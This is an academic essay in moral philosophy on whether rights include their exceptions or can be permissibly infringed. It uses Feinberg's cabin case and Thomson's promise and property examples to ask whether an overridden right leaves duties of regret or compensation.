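# Specified and general rights, and whether an overridden right leaves a moral remainder

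## The cabin case: four claims about a right that cannot all be true

A moral right protects a person against certain kinds of treatment, whether or not any law does. Almost everyone who believes in such rights also believes that in some emergencies one person may do what another person's right seems to forbid. Philosophers disagree about what happens to the right in those emergencies. Specificationists hold that a right, fully stated, includes its justified exceptions, so it never covered the emergency. Generalists hold that the right is as broad as it sounds and did cover the emergency, but that something weightier overrode it. The two camps mostly agree about which acts are permissible, but they disagree about the structure of rights and about why someone who acted permissibly might still owe something afterwards.

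Much of the argument concerns one example. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Joel Feinberg (1977) describes a backpacker caught in a sudden, life-threatening blizzard in high mountain country. She comes across an empty cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter and clearly private property. She smashes a window and shelters inside for three days until the storm passes, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture in the fireplace. Feinberg thought it obvious that she was justified, and just as obvious that she had infringed the owner's rights and owed him compensation. The cabin was a side issue in a lecture about the right to life. Feinberg was asking in what sense a right could be absolute, and he used property as the easiest example of a right that is not absolute.

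The owner's right is what philosophers call a claim-right, or claim, which is a right held against somebody who has a matching duty to the holder. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld worked out this pairing for law. On his account, "the owner has a claim that the hiker stay out" and "the hiker has a duty to the owner to stay out" state the same fact. Feinberg contrasts a claim with a mere liberty, which is less than the cabin owner has. If John Doe is merely at liberty to do something, he has no duty not to do it, but his liberty doesn't give anyone else a duty, and other people may be at liberty to get in his way.

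Duties of this kind are always owed to someone. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) calls Hohfeld's duty a "two-hat" concept because it involves two people, the one who has the duty and the one to whom she owes it. "Ought" has only one hat, for the person who ought to act. Much of the argument below depends on this difference.

### How the contradiction arises

In 1995 Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, boiled Feinberg's example down to four claims, each of which looks true:

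1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty to stay out unless the owner gives permission.
3. So it is impermissible for anyone else to use the cabin without that permission.
4. But the hiker may use it without permission.

The step from (1) to (2) relies on the pairing of claims with duties. The step from (2) to (3) relies on the idea that if someone has a duty not to do something, it is impermissible for her to do it. Since (3) covers everybody except the owner, it implies that the hiker may not use the cabin, which contradicts (4), that she may.

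Claims (3) and (4) contradict each other even without (1) and (2). Anyone who thinks the hiker may enter the cabin must therefore reject (3) as it stands, whatever else they reject. The rival views disagree about how far back in the chain of claims the mistake lies. When Shafer-Landau writes of a view "abandoning" one of the claims, he is best read as meaning that the view locates the mistake there.

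The clash also follows more directly from Hohfeld's scheme. He calls the absence of a duty a privilege. As Thomson explains, one person has a privilege, as regards another, of doing something exactly when the other has no claim that she not do it. So if "the hiker may enter" means that she has a privilege as regards the owner, then the owner has no claim that she stay out, and generalism is false by definition. A generalist has to use "may" to mean that entering is not wrong, all things considered, even though the hiker has no such privilege.

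### Denying that the hiker may enter

One could reject (4). Shafer-Landau treats this as a last resort, since it would require the hiker to freeze to death inches from the door out of respect for property. He adds that even Robert Nozick, a libertarian who treats rights as constraints on pursuing good results, allows them to lapse in cases of "catastrophic moral horror". This overstates Nozick's concession. As Thomson had already pointed out in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), Nozick called the question open and said he hoped largely to avoid it.

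On a softer version, the hiker does wrong but nobody should blame her. Thomson considers this idea in a case of her own, where a child will soon die without a certain drug and the only supply within reach is in a locked box on the back porch of someone who is out of town. Thomson thinks that rescuers may break open the box, and she denies that this is an excused wrong. An excuse needs grounds. A man who smashes the box in a rage that its owner provoked acts wrongly, and the provocation is his excuse. Another man's excuse might be that he was frantic with worry, or not fully aware of what he was doing. But the rescuers can act calmly after weighing everything, and the child need not be theirs, so it is hard to see what their excuse would be.

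Under Thomson's tentative test, an agent who ought not to have acted has at most an excuse. A bystander who told the rescuers "you ought not go ahead" would be saying something false, so their act needs no excuse. The same seems true of the hiker.

Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, imagines an unforeseeable computer glitch that sends an email in someone's name, giving the recipient permission to do something. The recipient does it, and the supposed sender, who never agreed, suffers heavy losses. Spafford concludes that the recipient acts impermissibly but is not to blame, because all the evidence pointed to consent. The hiker, by contrast, knows that the furniture is not hers and that nobody has said she may burn it. If she is not at fault, that is because of the blizzard, not because of a false belief.

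### Narrowing the right or making it provisional

Shafer-Landau himself gives up (1). The owner never had an exclusive right to the cabin, only a right to keep others out except in certain kinds of emergency. This narrower right is absolute. It entails real duties, and breaching those duties is always impermissible, but the hiker breaches none of them. (Spafford distinguishes a variant, which he credits to Christopher Heath Wellman, on which the owner's claim exists only if the hiker's survival does not depend on using the cabin.)

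Thomson observes that specificationism and the view that the hiker does wrong but has an excuse both come from the inclination to regard all rights as absolute, so that infringing a right is always wrong. The excuse view keeps this principle by counting the hiker's act as wrong, while specificationism keeps it by narrowing the right so that it doesn't cover the act.

The prima facie view makes the right provisional. Feinberg takes it from William Frankena, who held that certain human rights are only prima facie rights. A person is always presumed to have such a right, and the presumption amounts to an actual right unless someone else's more stringent right conflicts with it. In the blizzard, a more stringent right conflicts with the owner's, so the owner has only a prima facie right and the hiker has only a prima facie duty to stay out. A merely prima facie duty does not make it impermissible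 to enter, so (3) does not follow. Claims (1) and (2) survive in a weakened form, and Shafer-Landau counts this as abandoning (3).

### Keeping the right and allowing its infringement

Generalists hold that the owner has an actual, unweakened right during the storm, and that the hiker acts against it permissibly. Most of the vocabulary for this view comes from Thomson. In her 1977 paper, if someone has a right that a certain thing not be the case, we infringe that right "if and only if we bring about that it is the case". We violate it if we also "act wrongly in so doing". A permissible infringement is therefore not a violation. The rescuers who break open the drug box infringe several of the owner's property rights and violate none of them.

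Generalists call a right overridden when it may permissibly be infringed in this way. A right's stringency is how much it takes to override it. The child's need overrides the owner's rights over his box and his drug, but it would not override his right not to be killed, even if killing him were the only way to save the child. An absolute right would be infinitely stringent, and every infringement of it would be a violation. Thomson also thinks a right is more stringent the more its holder values what it protects. She thinks the rescuers may go ahead if the box and the drug mean little to the owner, even after he has refused them over the telephone, but must withdraw if he values them immensely and for no morally suspect reason.

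A generalist evidently accepts the owner's right and the hiker's permission, and so must reject (2) or (3). Shafer-Landau, who calls generalists infringement theorists, complains that they had never said which they reject, and he thinks neither choice will work. He argues that having a full-fledged duty not to do something just is being forbidden to do it, so nobody can accept the duty in (2) and reject the prohibition in (3). The alternative is to deny that the owner's right puts the hiker under any duty, but Shafer-Landau cannot see how a right would protect its holder if other people had no duty to respect it.

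The complaint is a little hard on Feinberg. In the lecture Shafer-Landau is discussing, Feinberg concludes that a person may on occasion "justifiably fail to discharge one's duty", which keeps (2) and drops (3). But he does not explain how something can be a real duty if one may leave it undone, and Shafer-Landau finds this idea unintelligible.

In her 1990 book, Thomson argues that Hohfeld's "duty" has no exact synonym in ordinary moral talk. It names whatever constraint a claim places on the behaviour of the person the claim is against, which leaves open what that constraint is. "Duty" cannot be equivalent to "ought". Suppose A lets B onto his land, but B has promised C to stay off it. B has a duty to C to stay off, but no such duty to A, and "B ought to stay off" does not specify to whom B would be answerable.

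The duty might still entail the "ought", and Thomson grants that the idea is attractive. It would make for a simpler theory, and people who say "I have a right that you do this" do seem to think they have settled the matter. But suppose someone has promised to be in her office at four, and her son falls ill and needs to go to hospital. It is at least not obvious that she still ought to be in her office at four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights reports Gopal Sreenivasan's related point that the definition of a claim-right fixes the direction of the matching duty but leaves its strength open.

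So a generalist can answer the complaint by rejecting (3). As Spafford sets out the view, the owner has his claim and the hiker has the matching duty, but it does not follow that she ought to stay out. This answer uses "duty" in a sense that Shafer-Landau does not recognise. He could also reply that a duty it is permissible not to perform looks very like the prima facie theorist's duty.

Soriano, in *Resolving Conflicts of Rights*, suggests instead keeping (1) but removing the word "exclusive". This seems to concede too much. Soriano concludes that the hiker has no duty to the owner in the blizzard, whereas Feinberg thinks she has one and justifiably does not fulfil it. A right that puts the hiker under no duty is also hard to distinguish from the specificationist's.

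Some of the trouble may lie in the word "right". Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, distinguishes contributory rights, which are weighty considerations in a moral argument that are sometimes outweighed, from resultant rights, which are the argument's final verdicts. This distinction removes much of the apparent paradox in the cabin case. If the owner's right is contributory, (1) is true and (3) does not follow. If it is resultant, (3) does follow, but (1) is false, because a verdict that took the blizzard into account would not keep the hiker out. Brink thinks that people use the word both ways and are entitled to, but he regards the contributory sense as primary. He would drop Thomson's two terms and say that contributory rights may sometimes be permissibly violated. A specificationist can accept the distinction and still insist that only the verdicts should be called rights.

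The choice between these views matters for what the hiker owes afterward. If the owner's right was still in force when the hiker broke the window, her infringing it is a natural explanation of why she must pay for the glass. If the right never covered that situation, any debt she has must have another source.

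## What is meant by a moral remainder

If the hiker must pay for the window although she did nothing wrong in breaking it, her debt is a moral remainder, also called a moral residue. The term covers whatever an agent should still feel or do after she has permissibly set back somebody's interests. The idea came from a debate about moral dilemmas, not from the theory of rights. Philosophers in that debate disagreed over whether a person can be under two moral requirements when she can meet only one.

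Bernard Williams's influential essay "Ethical Consistency" (1965), reprinted in *Problems of the Self*, compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs cannot both be true, and decides which is false, no longer believes it. But someone who wants two things and can have only one may go on wanting the other after she has chosen, and if the chance has gone for good, the desire can return as regret for what she missed. Williams thought that moral requirements resemble desires in this respect. A man who breaks a promise because breaking it is for the best may regret it, and may try to "make it up" to the person he let down, without doubting that he chose correctly. Williams concluded that moral conflicts are not "all soluble without remainder".

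Williams's extreme example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who killed his daughter so that his expedition could go on to Troy. Williams says that Agamemnon lies awake afterwards "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty", and that only a glib moralist would call him irrational for this, even if he accepted all the arguments for killing her.

Ruth Barcan Marcus defended a similar view in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). Greenspan (1983) explains it with the case of a doctor who ought to save each of two patients who need him equally, but cannot save both. Marcus denied that such cases make a moral code inconsistent, because a set of rules is consistent if people could obey them all in some possible world. She also held that guilt is still appropriate afterwards, and that dilemmas give people a reason to arrange things so that fewer arise.

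### The argument from residue

Thomson restates the argument with a trivial case. She has promised C a banana and then promised D a banana, and she finds that she has only one. Suppose that C should get it because the promise to him came first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. She ought to give C a banana, and she does.
2. Afterwards it is fitting for her to feel remorse or guilt about D, and to make amends for whatever D lost.
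3. Neither would be fitting unless it had also been true that she ought to give D a banana.
4. So that was true as well, even though she could not do both.

Suppose someone has promised a banana to C and another to D but cannot keep both promises. It is odd to conclude that she ought to give C a banana and ought to give D a banana, because this does not help her if she asks what she ought to do. Williams avoided outright contradiction by holding that she ought to keep each promise, but that it does not follow that she ought to keep both. He observed that Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Thomson thinks that English speakers do not use "ought" this way, and that nobody ought to do each of two things if she cannot do both.

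Another version of the argument concerns conflicts that neither side wins. The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* entry is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. If guilt is appropriate whichever he chooses, and guilt is appropriate only for doing wrong, then he does wrong either way. The entry counts a conflict as a genuine dilemma only if neither requirement overrides the other, so the cabin case does not qualify, because the hiker's survival plainly matters more than the owner's furniture. The version relevant to the theory of rights is therefore the one in which one side wins. The appeal to guilt is weakest in that version, and Greenspan objects that guilt is unreasonable when one option is clearly right.

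Earl Conee's "Against Moral Dilemmas" (1982) argues against step 2, as Terrance McConnell had in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the objection, everyone agrees that a person in this position should feel bad in some way. But guilt and remorse include the belief that one has done wrong, and regret does not. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain she causes, but will rightly not think she has done wrong. Insisting that the promise-breaker should feel guilt, and not just regret, therefore assumes the argument's conclusion.

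Williams anticipated part of this objection, that regret after acting for the best is only natural distress at having hurt someone and has no bearing on what the agent ought to have done. He answered that such distress cannot explain regret over a broken promise, which must arise from a moral thought. That seems right, but the thought could simply be "I broke my promise to him" rather than "I ought to have kept it". Fives (2024) makes the related objection that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

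Thomson's main target is step 3. She thinks it rests on what she calls the Simplifying Idea, the assumption that a moral consideration can have force only by entailing that somebody ought to do something. Without that assumption, the fact that she broke her promise to D might by itself explain why she must make amends. (Williams himself later called it a mistake to "try to make everything into obligations".) Something still has to connect the broken promise with the amends. Thomson thinks it is D's claim, and she supports this view with the case of a manufacturer who can fulfil only one of two contracts.

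Generalists about rights therefore need to show only that D's claim and the matching duty to D were in force when the promisor broke her word. They don't need the paradoxical conclusion that two incompatible "oughts" were true at once. The amends are much better evidence for this claim and duty than the guilt is, because someone can make amends without believing that she did wrong.

### Feelings and debts

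Philosophers have applied the word "remainder" to states of mind and also to things that one person has to do for another.

| Remainder | Feeling or debt? | Due to a particular person? |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Feeling | No. A bystander can have it too |
| Agent-regret | Feeling about one's own act | No, though it usually concerns a victim |
| Guilt or remorse | Feeling, usually with the belief that one did wrong | Not necessarily |
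| Explanation | Debt, often a small one | Yes, to the person let down |
| Apology | Debt that also expresses a feeling | Yes, though some think only fault creates it |
| Compensation | Debt | Yes, to the person who bore the loss |

In *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights*, Frederick Schauer complains that an account confined to remorse and regret is "unduly infringer-centric", and he would rather ask what the victim should get. For example, someone who cancels lunch because of a family emergency might offer to reschedule at the other person's convenience and pay the whole bill. The two sorts of remainder also differ in who can deal with them, since an insurer could pay for the cabin owner's window but could not regret breaking it on the hiker's behalf.

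Plain regret does not require involvement, since it is appropriate to regret a fire that damaged a neighbour's house. Williams uses "agent-regret" for the regret people feel about what they themselves have done, even when they know they were not at fault. His example is a lorry driver who blamelessly runs over a child. In a passage that the legal scholar Voyiakis quotes, Williams writes that our sympathy for the driver presupposes "something special about his relation to the happening". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar accident, in which a careful driver named Bill kills a boy who has sledded into the road. Bill would be correct to say that he regrets the death but has nothing to feel guilty about and owes the parents no apology, but it is hard to imagine anyone being so detached.

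Unlike the hiker when she decided to burn the furniture, these drivers did not have to choose between duties. Agent-regret seems to follow from having caused a harm, so it is weak evidence of whether a duty survived being overridden. The encyclopedia also reports a psychological explanation for why such feelings are so common. Moral emotions, on this account, are fast, automatic responses that people tend to have whenever they do something that is normally wrong, even if this time they are justified. If so, the hiker would probably feel uneasy about smashing the window whether or not the owner's right applied in a blizzard.

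*Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* rejects the usual view that guilt includes the thought that one has done wrong, and argues that agent-regret is a kind of guilt. This would make sense of the drivers' feelings, but it would not help the argument from residue. If guilt can be fitting without wrongdoing, fitting guilt no longer shows that the agent ought to have done something else.

### What a blameless promise-breaker owes

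In "Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma" (1983), Philippa Foot doubts that the debts survive. She imagines missing an appointment because she has to look after the victim of an accident. She would say she was sorry, meaning that she regretted it, but if it was not her fault she would not apologise. She writes, "I certainly do not have to 'make restitution'".

Thomson finds this "remarkably cavalier" and asks whether Foot can really believe that she may at will make others bear the whole burden of her altruism. Thomson accepts that when someone goes to the aid of a third party, other people may have to bear part of the burden, but she denies that the rescuer may leave them with all of it. She also suspects that Foot was thinking of ordinary missed appointments, where the other person suffers only inconvenience and it is hard even to imagine what restitution would be. Foot's view is plausible for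 those cases, but much less plausible if the other person gave up a week's wages to be there. W. D. Ross thought that even someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the promisee in some way.

One can accept that an overridden right leaves further duties without accepting that moral dilemmas exist. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) allows that a person who violates an obligation without acting wrongly may still have to explain, apologise or compensate. But it holds that the situation was a genuine dilemma only if there are also grounds for blame or guilt.

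Thomson does not think that every broken promise creates a debt. If she promises to be in her office at four, and a student stakes his house and car on her being there, he is responsible for his loss if she is not. A victim may also have to bear a loss that he can absorb far more easily than the promise-breaker can.

She is stricter still about guilt. If the promisor buys a release in advance, or pays for the loss afterwards, Thomson says she has nothing to regret beyond being out of pocket. If it turns out that the breach did no harm, she should be relieved. Guilt and remorse are clearly in place only where the breach causes harm or loss and at least one of these is also true:

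- It was the promisor's fault that she did not keep the promise.
- She could have tried to negotiate a release in advance, but did not.
- She can compensate for the harm or loss, but does not.

In each case the promisor failed to do something that she ought to have done and could have done. That explains her guilt without a second "ought" that she could not have obeyed. Thomson perhaps goes too far in saying that someone who has compensated the promisee has nothing left to regret. She says herself that, other things being equal, it is not good enough to break a promise and compensate for the loss, and a conscientious person might well regret having had to do so.

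In the remaining case, the promisor was never at fault but caused a loss that she cannot make good. Thomson expects her to lie awake with profound regret. Thomson thinks guilt would be irrational, but it might be hard to tell whether the promisor felt guilt or regret, and Thomson distrusts any theory that depends on such fine distinctions. Thomson thinks the tragic examples are so persuasive because they involve losses beyond compensation. Nothing could compensate for the death of Agamemnon's daughter, or for what the student's mother would lose through his choice.

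The cabin case somewhat supports this diagnosis. A hiker who burns a chair can replace it, and few people would expect her to feel guilty once she had. If she had burned the only photographs of the owner's dead parents, she would probably feel much worse, though she would be just as justified in lighting the fire. Lisa Tessman (2015) also treats losses that nothing can counterbalance as special, but she draws the opposite conclusion from Thomson's. Tessman holds that the requirements not to impose such losses can conflict, and that an agent facing such a conflict will fail morally whatever she does.

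### From a loss to a right

People sometimes have reason to make up for someone's loss even when that person had no right to what they lost. In Simon Blackburn's example, a coach rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda. Belinda had no right to a place, but it would still be basic decency for the coach to talk to her afterwards, encourage her and offer her tips. Similarly, the medic would regret the soldier's pain even if he had waived any right he had against it by begging her to operate.

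Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes between outweighing an obligation and cancelling it. If D tells the promisor to forget about the banana, he cancels her obligation, and she has nothing to make up to him. If another person's emergency outweighs the promise, D has still lost something that counted. A remainder is a sign that something of moral weight was outweighed, but it doesn't identify what. In the blizzard the owner lost his food, his furniture and the privacy of his house, and both camps can agree that these mattered and that the hiker should pay. Generalists add that his right to keep her out was also outweighed. Specificationists say that only his interests were at stake, so the hiker's debt can settle the dispute only if it could not have arisen without the infringement of a right.

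## Thomson's argument that an overridden right persists

Thomson thinks the debt does depend on a right. She argued this in 1977 with the locked box case, in which rescuers take an absent owner's drug to save a dying child. She says the rescuers will afterwards have to pay some, if not all, of the cost of mending the box and replacing the drug. The owner may turn the money down and say that in the circumstances he doesn't mind bearing the loss, but they must at least offer it. She asks why they would have to offer anything if he had no right that they leave his box and drug alone.

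Thomson's opponents can allow the owner only a narrower right, that nobody take his drug without his consent when no child needs it to stay alive. The rescuers never acted against that right, because a child did need the drug, so it can't explain why they owe him payment. If the owner had the broader right, they did act against it, which explains the debt. Thomson concludes that he still had the broader right when they took the drug, and that it was permissible for them to infringe it.

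Thomson had been more confident a year earlier. In *Self-Defense and Rights* (1976), she told much the same story about a locked freezer full of steak and a child with a terrible protein deficiency. She wrote that owing compensation shows "conclusively" that the person who broke in did something the owner had a right that he not do. In 1977 she still says that the debt shows this, but she no longer says "conclusively". She also avoids calling the payment compensation, because she has come to think that its main point is to share the burden of saving the child.

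### What the thing is worth to its owner

Suppose the rescuers can reach the owner by telephone, and he refuses. Thomson admits that going ahead seems more suspect in this case, since they would be acting against his wishes and not merely without his consent. But the refusal itself can't make the difference. If the rescuers knew that an absent owner would have refused, breaking the box would be no better than breaking it after he had refused. Anyone who would let them go ahead only in his absence must be assuming a good chance that he would have agreed.

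Thomson thinks that whether rescuers may destroy someone's property to save a life depends on how much the owner values it. Suppose they can save a life by snapping a toothpick that means nothing to its owner, but he is feeling contrary and refuses. Thomson thinks they may snap it anyway. Now suppose they would have to burn the last remaining photograph of his dead mother or, at the extreme, destroy all the beautiful works of art in the world over their owners' protests. Thomson recognizes that some people would still put the life first, and she has considerable sympathy for them, but she disagrees.

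Thomson's thesis that a right is more stringent the more its holder values the thing would explain the difference between these cases. The need to save a life would override the right over the toothpick but might not override the right over the photograph. The thesis would also explain why the right to life is more stringent than the right not to have an arm broken, which is more stringent than most property rights. One would expect this link between stringency and value if rights arise in some way from people's interests. Thomson grants that none of this is an argument for the thesis, and that the thesis would need exceptions for irrational preferences and for preferences that somebody had immorally instilled. She also mentions a rival explanation, that the owner has a further right not to have his things used without reimbursement. The rescuers could not respect that right if the thing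 was irreplaceable.

People who would burn the photograph can still accept the thesis. They can say that the owner's right over the photograph is far more stringent than his right over the toothpick, but that a child's life overrides both.

Thomson later revised the thesis in *The Realm of Rights*, where she makes the stringency of a claim depend on how bad its infringement would be for the claim-holder. She treats this as an objective matter, so the claim-holder can be mistaken about it. If a kick in the shin would only bruise A, his claim against being kicked is weak, and she thinks one may kick him to save four lives. But if B has a disease that would make the same kick fatal, his claim not to be kicked is at least as stringent as his claim not to be killed.

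The revision handles the case of someone who treasures a toothpick for no good reason. On the 1977 thesis, his right over it is very stringent unless one of the exceptions applies. On the 1990 version, it is weak unless losing it really would be bad for him. The new version also implies that the source of a claim makes no difference to its stringency, so a claim is no weaker for coming from a promise. This matters because Thomson's fuller argument is mostly about promises.

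### The thesis that all claims are absolute

Thomson makes that argument in the third chapter of the book, against the thesis that all claims are absolute. In her sense, this means that if X has a claim against Y that p, then Y ought not let p fail, where p can be any state of affairs, such as Y's staying off X's land.

Besides its simplicity, the thesis has some intuitive support. A person who is not given what she has a claim to seems to have grounds for complaint, which suggests that whoever failed to give it to her is at fault. Some philosophers also connect the thesis with self-respect, since they think a person whose claims others ignore can tell herself that the fault is theirs and that she is not unimportant. Thomson thinks a weaker view can accommodate both points. A person who breaks a promise is at fault if she casually made incompatible promises, but not if sheer bad luck prevented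 her from keeping it. And self-respect is safe as long as claims have great weight and only special circumstances override them.

A more elaborate argument that all claims are absolute has two premises. If X has a claim, it seems that X may prevent Y from infringing it. And if X may prevent Y from doing something, it seems that Y ought not do it. Thomson rejects the first premise. Suppose a man who detests the pink plastic flamingo on your lawn is about to smash it with a sledgehammer, and you could stop him only by shooting him in the foot. You may not shoot him, but you still have a claim that he leave your flamingo alone. One could amend the premise to say that X may prevent the infringement if X has a permissible means of doing so. Thomson replies that this is trivial, because anyone may do anything she has a permissible means of doing, whether or not she has a claim.

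Thomson regards the thesis that all claims are absolute as part of the Simplifying Idea, on which a moral consideration matters only by entailing an "ought". She thinks the thesis makes it hard to explain why someone who rightly breaks a promise may owe the promisee amends. On Thomson's account, the promisor may owe amends because the promisee had a claim, and giving someone a claim includes taking on the possibility of having to make amends to him. But if all claims are absolute, the promisee had a claim only if the promisor ought to have kept her promise. Since it was right to break it, he had no claim, so a claim can't explain why she owes him amends.

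### Three ways of keeping claims absolute

In the case of the two promised bananas, someone promises C and D a banana each but has only one. If both promises created claims and all claims are absolute, she ought to give a banana to each of them. Thomson considers three replies that avoid this result.

The Denial Reply is that promises never create claims. Thomson finds this very implausible, because giving one's word seems to be a paradigm case of giving someone a claim. It would also be strange for promisees to plan around a promise if they thought it did not bind the promisor.

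Thomson calls the other two the External-Condition Reply and the Internal-Condition Reply. They use the same condition, that the promisor ought to do what she promised, but put it in different places:

- On the External-Condition Reply, X has a claim that Y do it, if and only if Y ought to do it.
- On the Internal-Condition Reply, X has a claim that Y do-it-if-and-only-if-Y-ought-to-do-it.

Suppose the promisor ought to give her only banana to E, who is starving. According to the External-Condition Reply, neither C nor D ever had a claim. According to the Internal-Condition Reply, each of them has a claim, and she satisfies both claims by feeding E. C's claim is only that she give him a banana if and only if she ought to. She ought not to and does not, so he gets everything he has a claim to.

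Either reply would make all claims absolute. Thomson objects that both replies reverse the natural order of explanation, because what a person ought to do seems to depend partly on what claims others have against her. But in this chapter she relies more on a different objection, which applies equally to the Denial Reply. She develops it with an example from business.

### The widget contracts

A manufacturer has contracted to supply 100 widgets to company C on Friday, and then another 100 to company D on the same day. Through no fault of hers, her regular supplier now can't deliver the materials, so she can make only 100 widgets. Without the widgets, each company may have to break contracts of its own. Suppose this would cost C $1,000 and D $800.

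Thomson thinks that, if there is time, the manufacturer must warn both companies so that they can reduce their losses, and must try to buy a release from at least one of them. Neither company has to release her for free, though it would be different if they demanded an extortionate price. It is probably cheaper to pay D, which stands to lose less, and deliver the widgets to C, but she may have reasons to prefer paying C and delivering to D. Either way, she must try to reach a satisfactory arrangement with both.

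If there is no time to negotiate, the manufacturer delivers the widgets to C, which made its contract first and has more to lose. D then loses $800, and Thomson thinks the manufacturer must absorb at least part of that loss.

On the External-Condition Reply, only C has a claim, since the manufacturer ought to deliver to C. D therefore has nothing to release her from, and it is hard to see why she should pay D for a release beforehand or for its loss afterwards. The reply also has an odder consequence, which Thomson does not mention. If the manufacturer buys a release from either company, she ought to deliver to the other, so only the other had a claim, and the company she paid had none to give up. Which company had a claim this morning would then depend on which one she pays this afternoon.

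The Internal-Condition Reply also leaves the manufacturer with no reason to pay D anything. It gives D a claim, but only a claim to receive the widgets if and only if she ought to deliver them to D. She fully satisfies that claim by delivering them to C.

According to Thomson, the simplest account is that both companies had a claim to 100 widgets on Friday. D could sell a release because it had a claim to give up. If D did not sell a release, the manufacturer owes D something for not delivering the widgets D had a claim to.

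A defender of absolute claims could say that the manufacturer should warn D out of ordinary consideration, since a warning gives D a chance to find widgets elsewhere. It is harder to explain why the manufacturer should need D's agreement and should expect to pay for it.

The defender might instead build the payment into the claim, so that D has a claim that the manufacturer either deliver the widgets, obtain a release, or compensate D for its losses. Thomson replies that this makes too much of compensation, because it implies that a promisor can meet her whole obligation just by paying. The defender could combine the conditions, so that the promisor has to perform unless something more important prevents it, and in that case has to pay. Thomson objects that this is complicated, when the view that all claims are absolute was supposed to make the theory of rights simpler. She does not say that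 it would give the wrong results. This objection is weaker than her others, since the combined condition takes only a sentence to state.

Thomson also explains why a promisor in particular has to look after the promisee. Suppose a person rents an apartment because the neighbours play chamber music every week. The neighbours have led him to expect music but have not invited him to rely on it. A promisor does invite reliance, and so takes on a responsibility to see that the promisee does not lose by it. Thomson calls promising a "liability-shouldering" device. This account of promises is plausible, but her opponents can use it against her. If inviting reliance is enough to make someone responsible for the resulting losses, the manufacturer could owe D money whether or not D still had a claim to the widgets.

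### Crossing a neighbour's land

That explanation does not apply when nobody has promised anything. Thomson imagines that B's child falls seriously ill, and that the shortest way to the hospital by far is across a corner of A's land. A has not given B permission, but B may clearly cross anyway.

If the corner is part of a meadow and B will do no harm, Thomson thinks B can cross without the slightest concern, although he would do well to tell A later. If crossing would severely damage plantings central to A's livelihood, B may still cross, but he should ask A first if there is time, and otherwise compensate A afterwards for at least some of the damage. Thomson again thinks it simplest to say that A had a claim that B stay off the land, although it is false that B ought to have stayed off.

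Her opponents can adapt the same three replies. They might deny that owning land gives a person any claim that others stay off it, but people buy land partly to get such claims. Or they might say that whether A has a claim, or what A has a claim to, depends on whether B ought to stay off. In that case B either infringed no claim or gave A everything A had a claim to, and either way A's claim does not explain why B has to pay for the plantings.

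The claim B infringed may not be the one Thomson names. B pays for the damaged plantings rather than for crossing the land, since in the meadow case he also crosses it and owes nothing. So the debt seems better evidence that A had a claim against the damage than against the crossing. But this doesn't help anyone who thinks all claims are absolute, because B would still have permissibly infringed one of A's claims.

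Thomson points out that the child is B's own. When the need is B's, people are likely to think that, other things being equal, he has no business making A pay any of the cost of meeting it. If the sick child is C's and B is only helping, they may well think that A should contribute too. B should still pay something, for the reason Thomson gave in reply to Foot.

This distinction fits what Thomson said about the locked box. The child in that case is just some child, and she said that the rescuers owe the owner some, if not all, of the cost. Feinberg's hiker breaks into the cabin to save herself, so by the same reasoning she would owe the full price of the window and the furniture, other things being equal. Thomson finds a similar pattern in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a Minnesota case about a ship that damaged a dock in a storm.

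### When an infringement leaves no debt

None of this commits Thomson to the view that every infringement creates a debt. In her 1976 lecture, she discusses a man who blows up a tank to stop its driver from running him down, and she does not think he owes the driver's heirs anything. She says the same about the driver of a runaway trolley who turns it away from five workmen and kills one. But she thinks that someone who kills a person threatening her life through no fault of his own does owe compensation, and she concludes that this killer infringed a right. In the tank case, there is no debt to serve as evidence of a right, but she thinks we can still say that the tank driver had one.

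In 1990, Thomson gives further reasons why a promise-breaker may owe less than the whole loss, or nothing. The promisee may have lost nothing, or too little to be worth making up. He may prefer to bear the loss himself out of friendship. The two may have good reason to share it, or an insurer may cover it. Sometimes, but not always, it matters that the promise-breaker was not at fault. Compensating someone is "an act like any other", and many things besides the broken promise bear on whether she has to do it.

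Spafford describes Thomson as accepting that whoever infringes a claim owes compensation, with exceptions that include blameless infringements. He complains that she gives no principled reason for excusing the blameless. She does not excuse them all, since the widget manufacturer is blameless and still has to bear part of D's loss. But it is fair to say that she offers no rule for deciding when a lack of fault matters.

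These exceptions do not refute her argument, because she infers a right from a debt, not the reverse. But they may weaken it a little. If so many other things help to determine who should bear a loss, some of them might create a debt even where there was no right.

### An inference to the simplest explanation

In her 1990 book, Thomson says repeatedly that persisting claims are the simplest explanation of why one needs to seek a release and to compensate. She reasons that if D had a claim, we would expect the manufacturer to owe D something, that the manufacturer does owe D something, and that D therefore probably had a claim. This argument would commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent if it were deductive.

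Soriano argues that Shafer-Landau commits a fallacy by expecting to find an infringed right wherever somebody owes compensation. According to Soriano, Thomson claims only that infringing a right leads to compensation, not that owing compensation implies an infringed right. This defence protects Thomson's theory but weakens her argument for it. If nobody could infer a right from a debt, the payment to the owner of the locked box would be no evidence that he had a right. Thomson needs the weaker claim that a debt is evidence of a right when other explanations of the debt are worse.

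So the strength of the argument depends on how well she surveys the other explanations of the debt. She argues well against the Denial Reply and the two condition replies, but all three are attempts to explain the debt by redescribing the claim. In the third chapter she does not rule out that the debt has some other source, and her own remarks about sharing burdens and inviting reliance suggest two possible sources.

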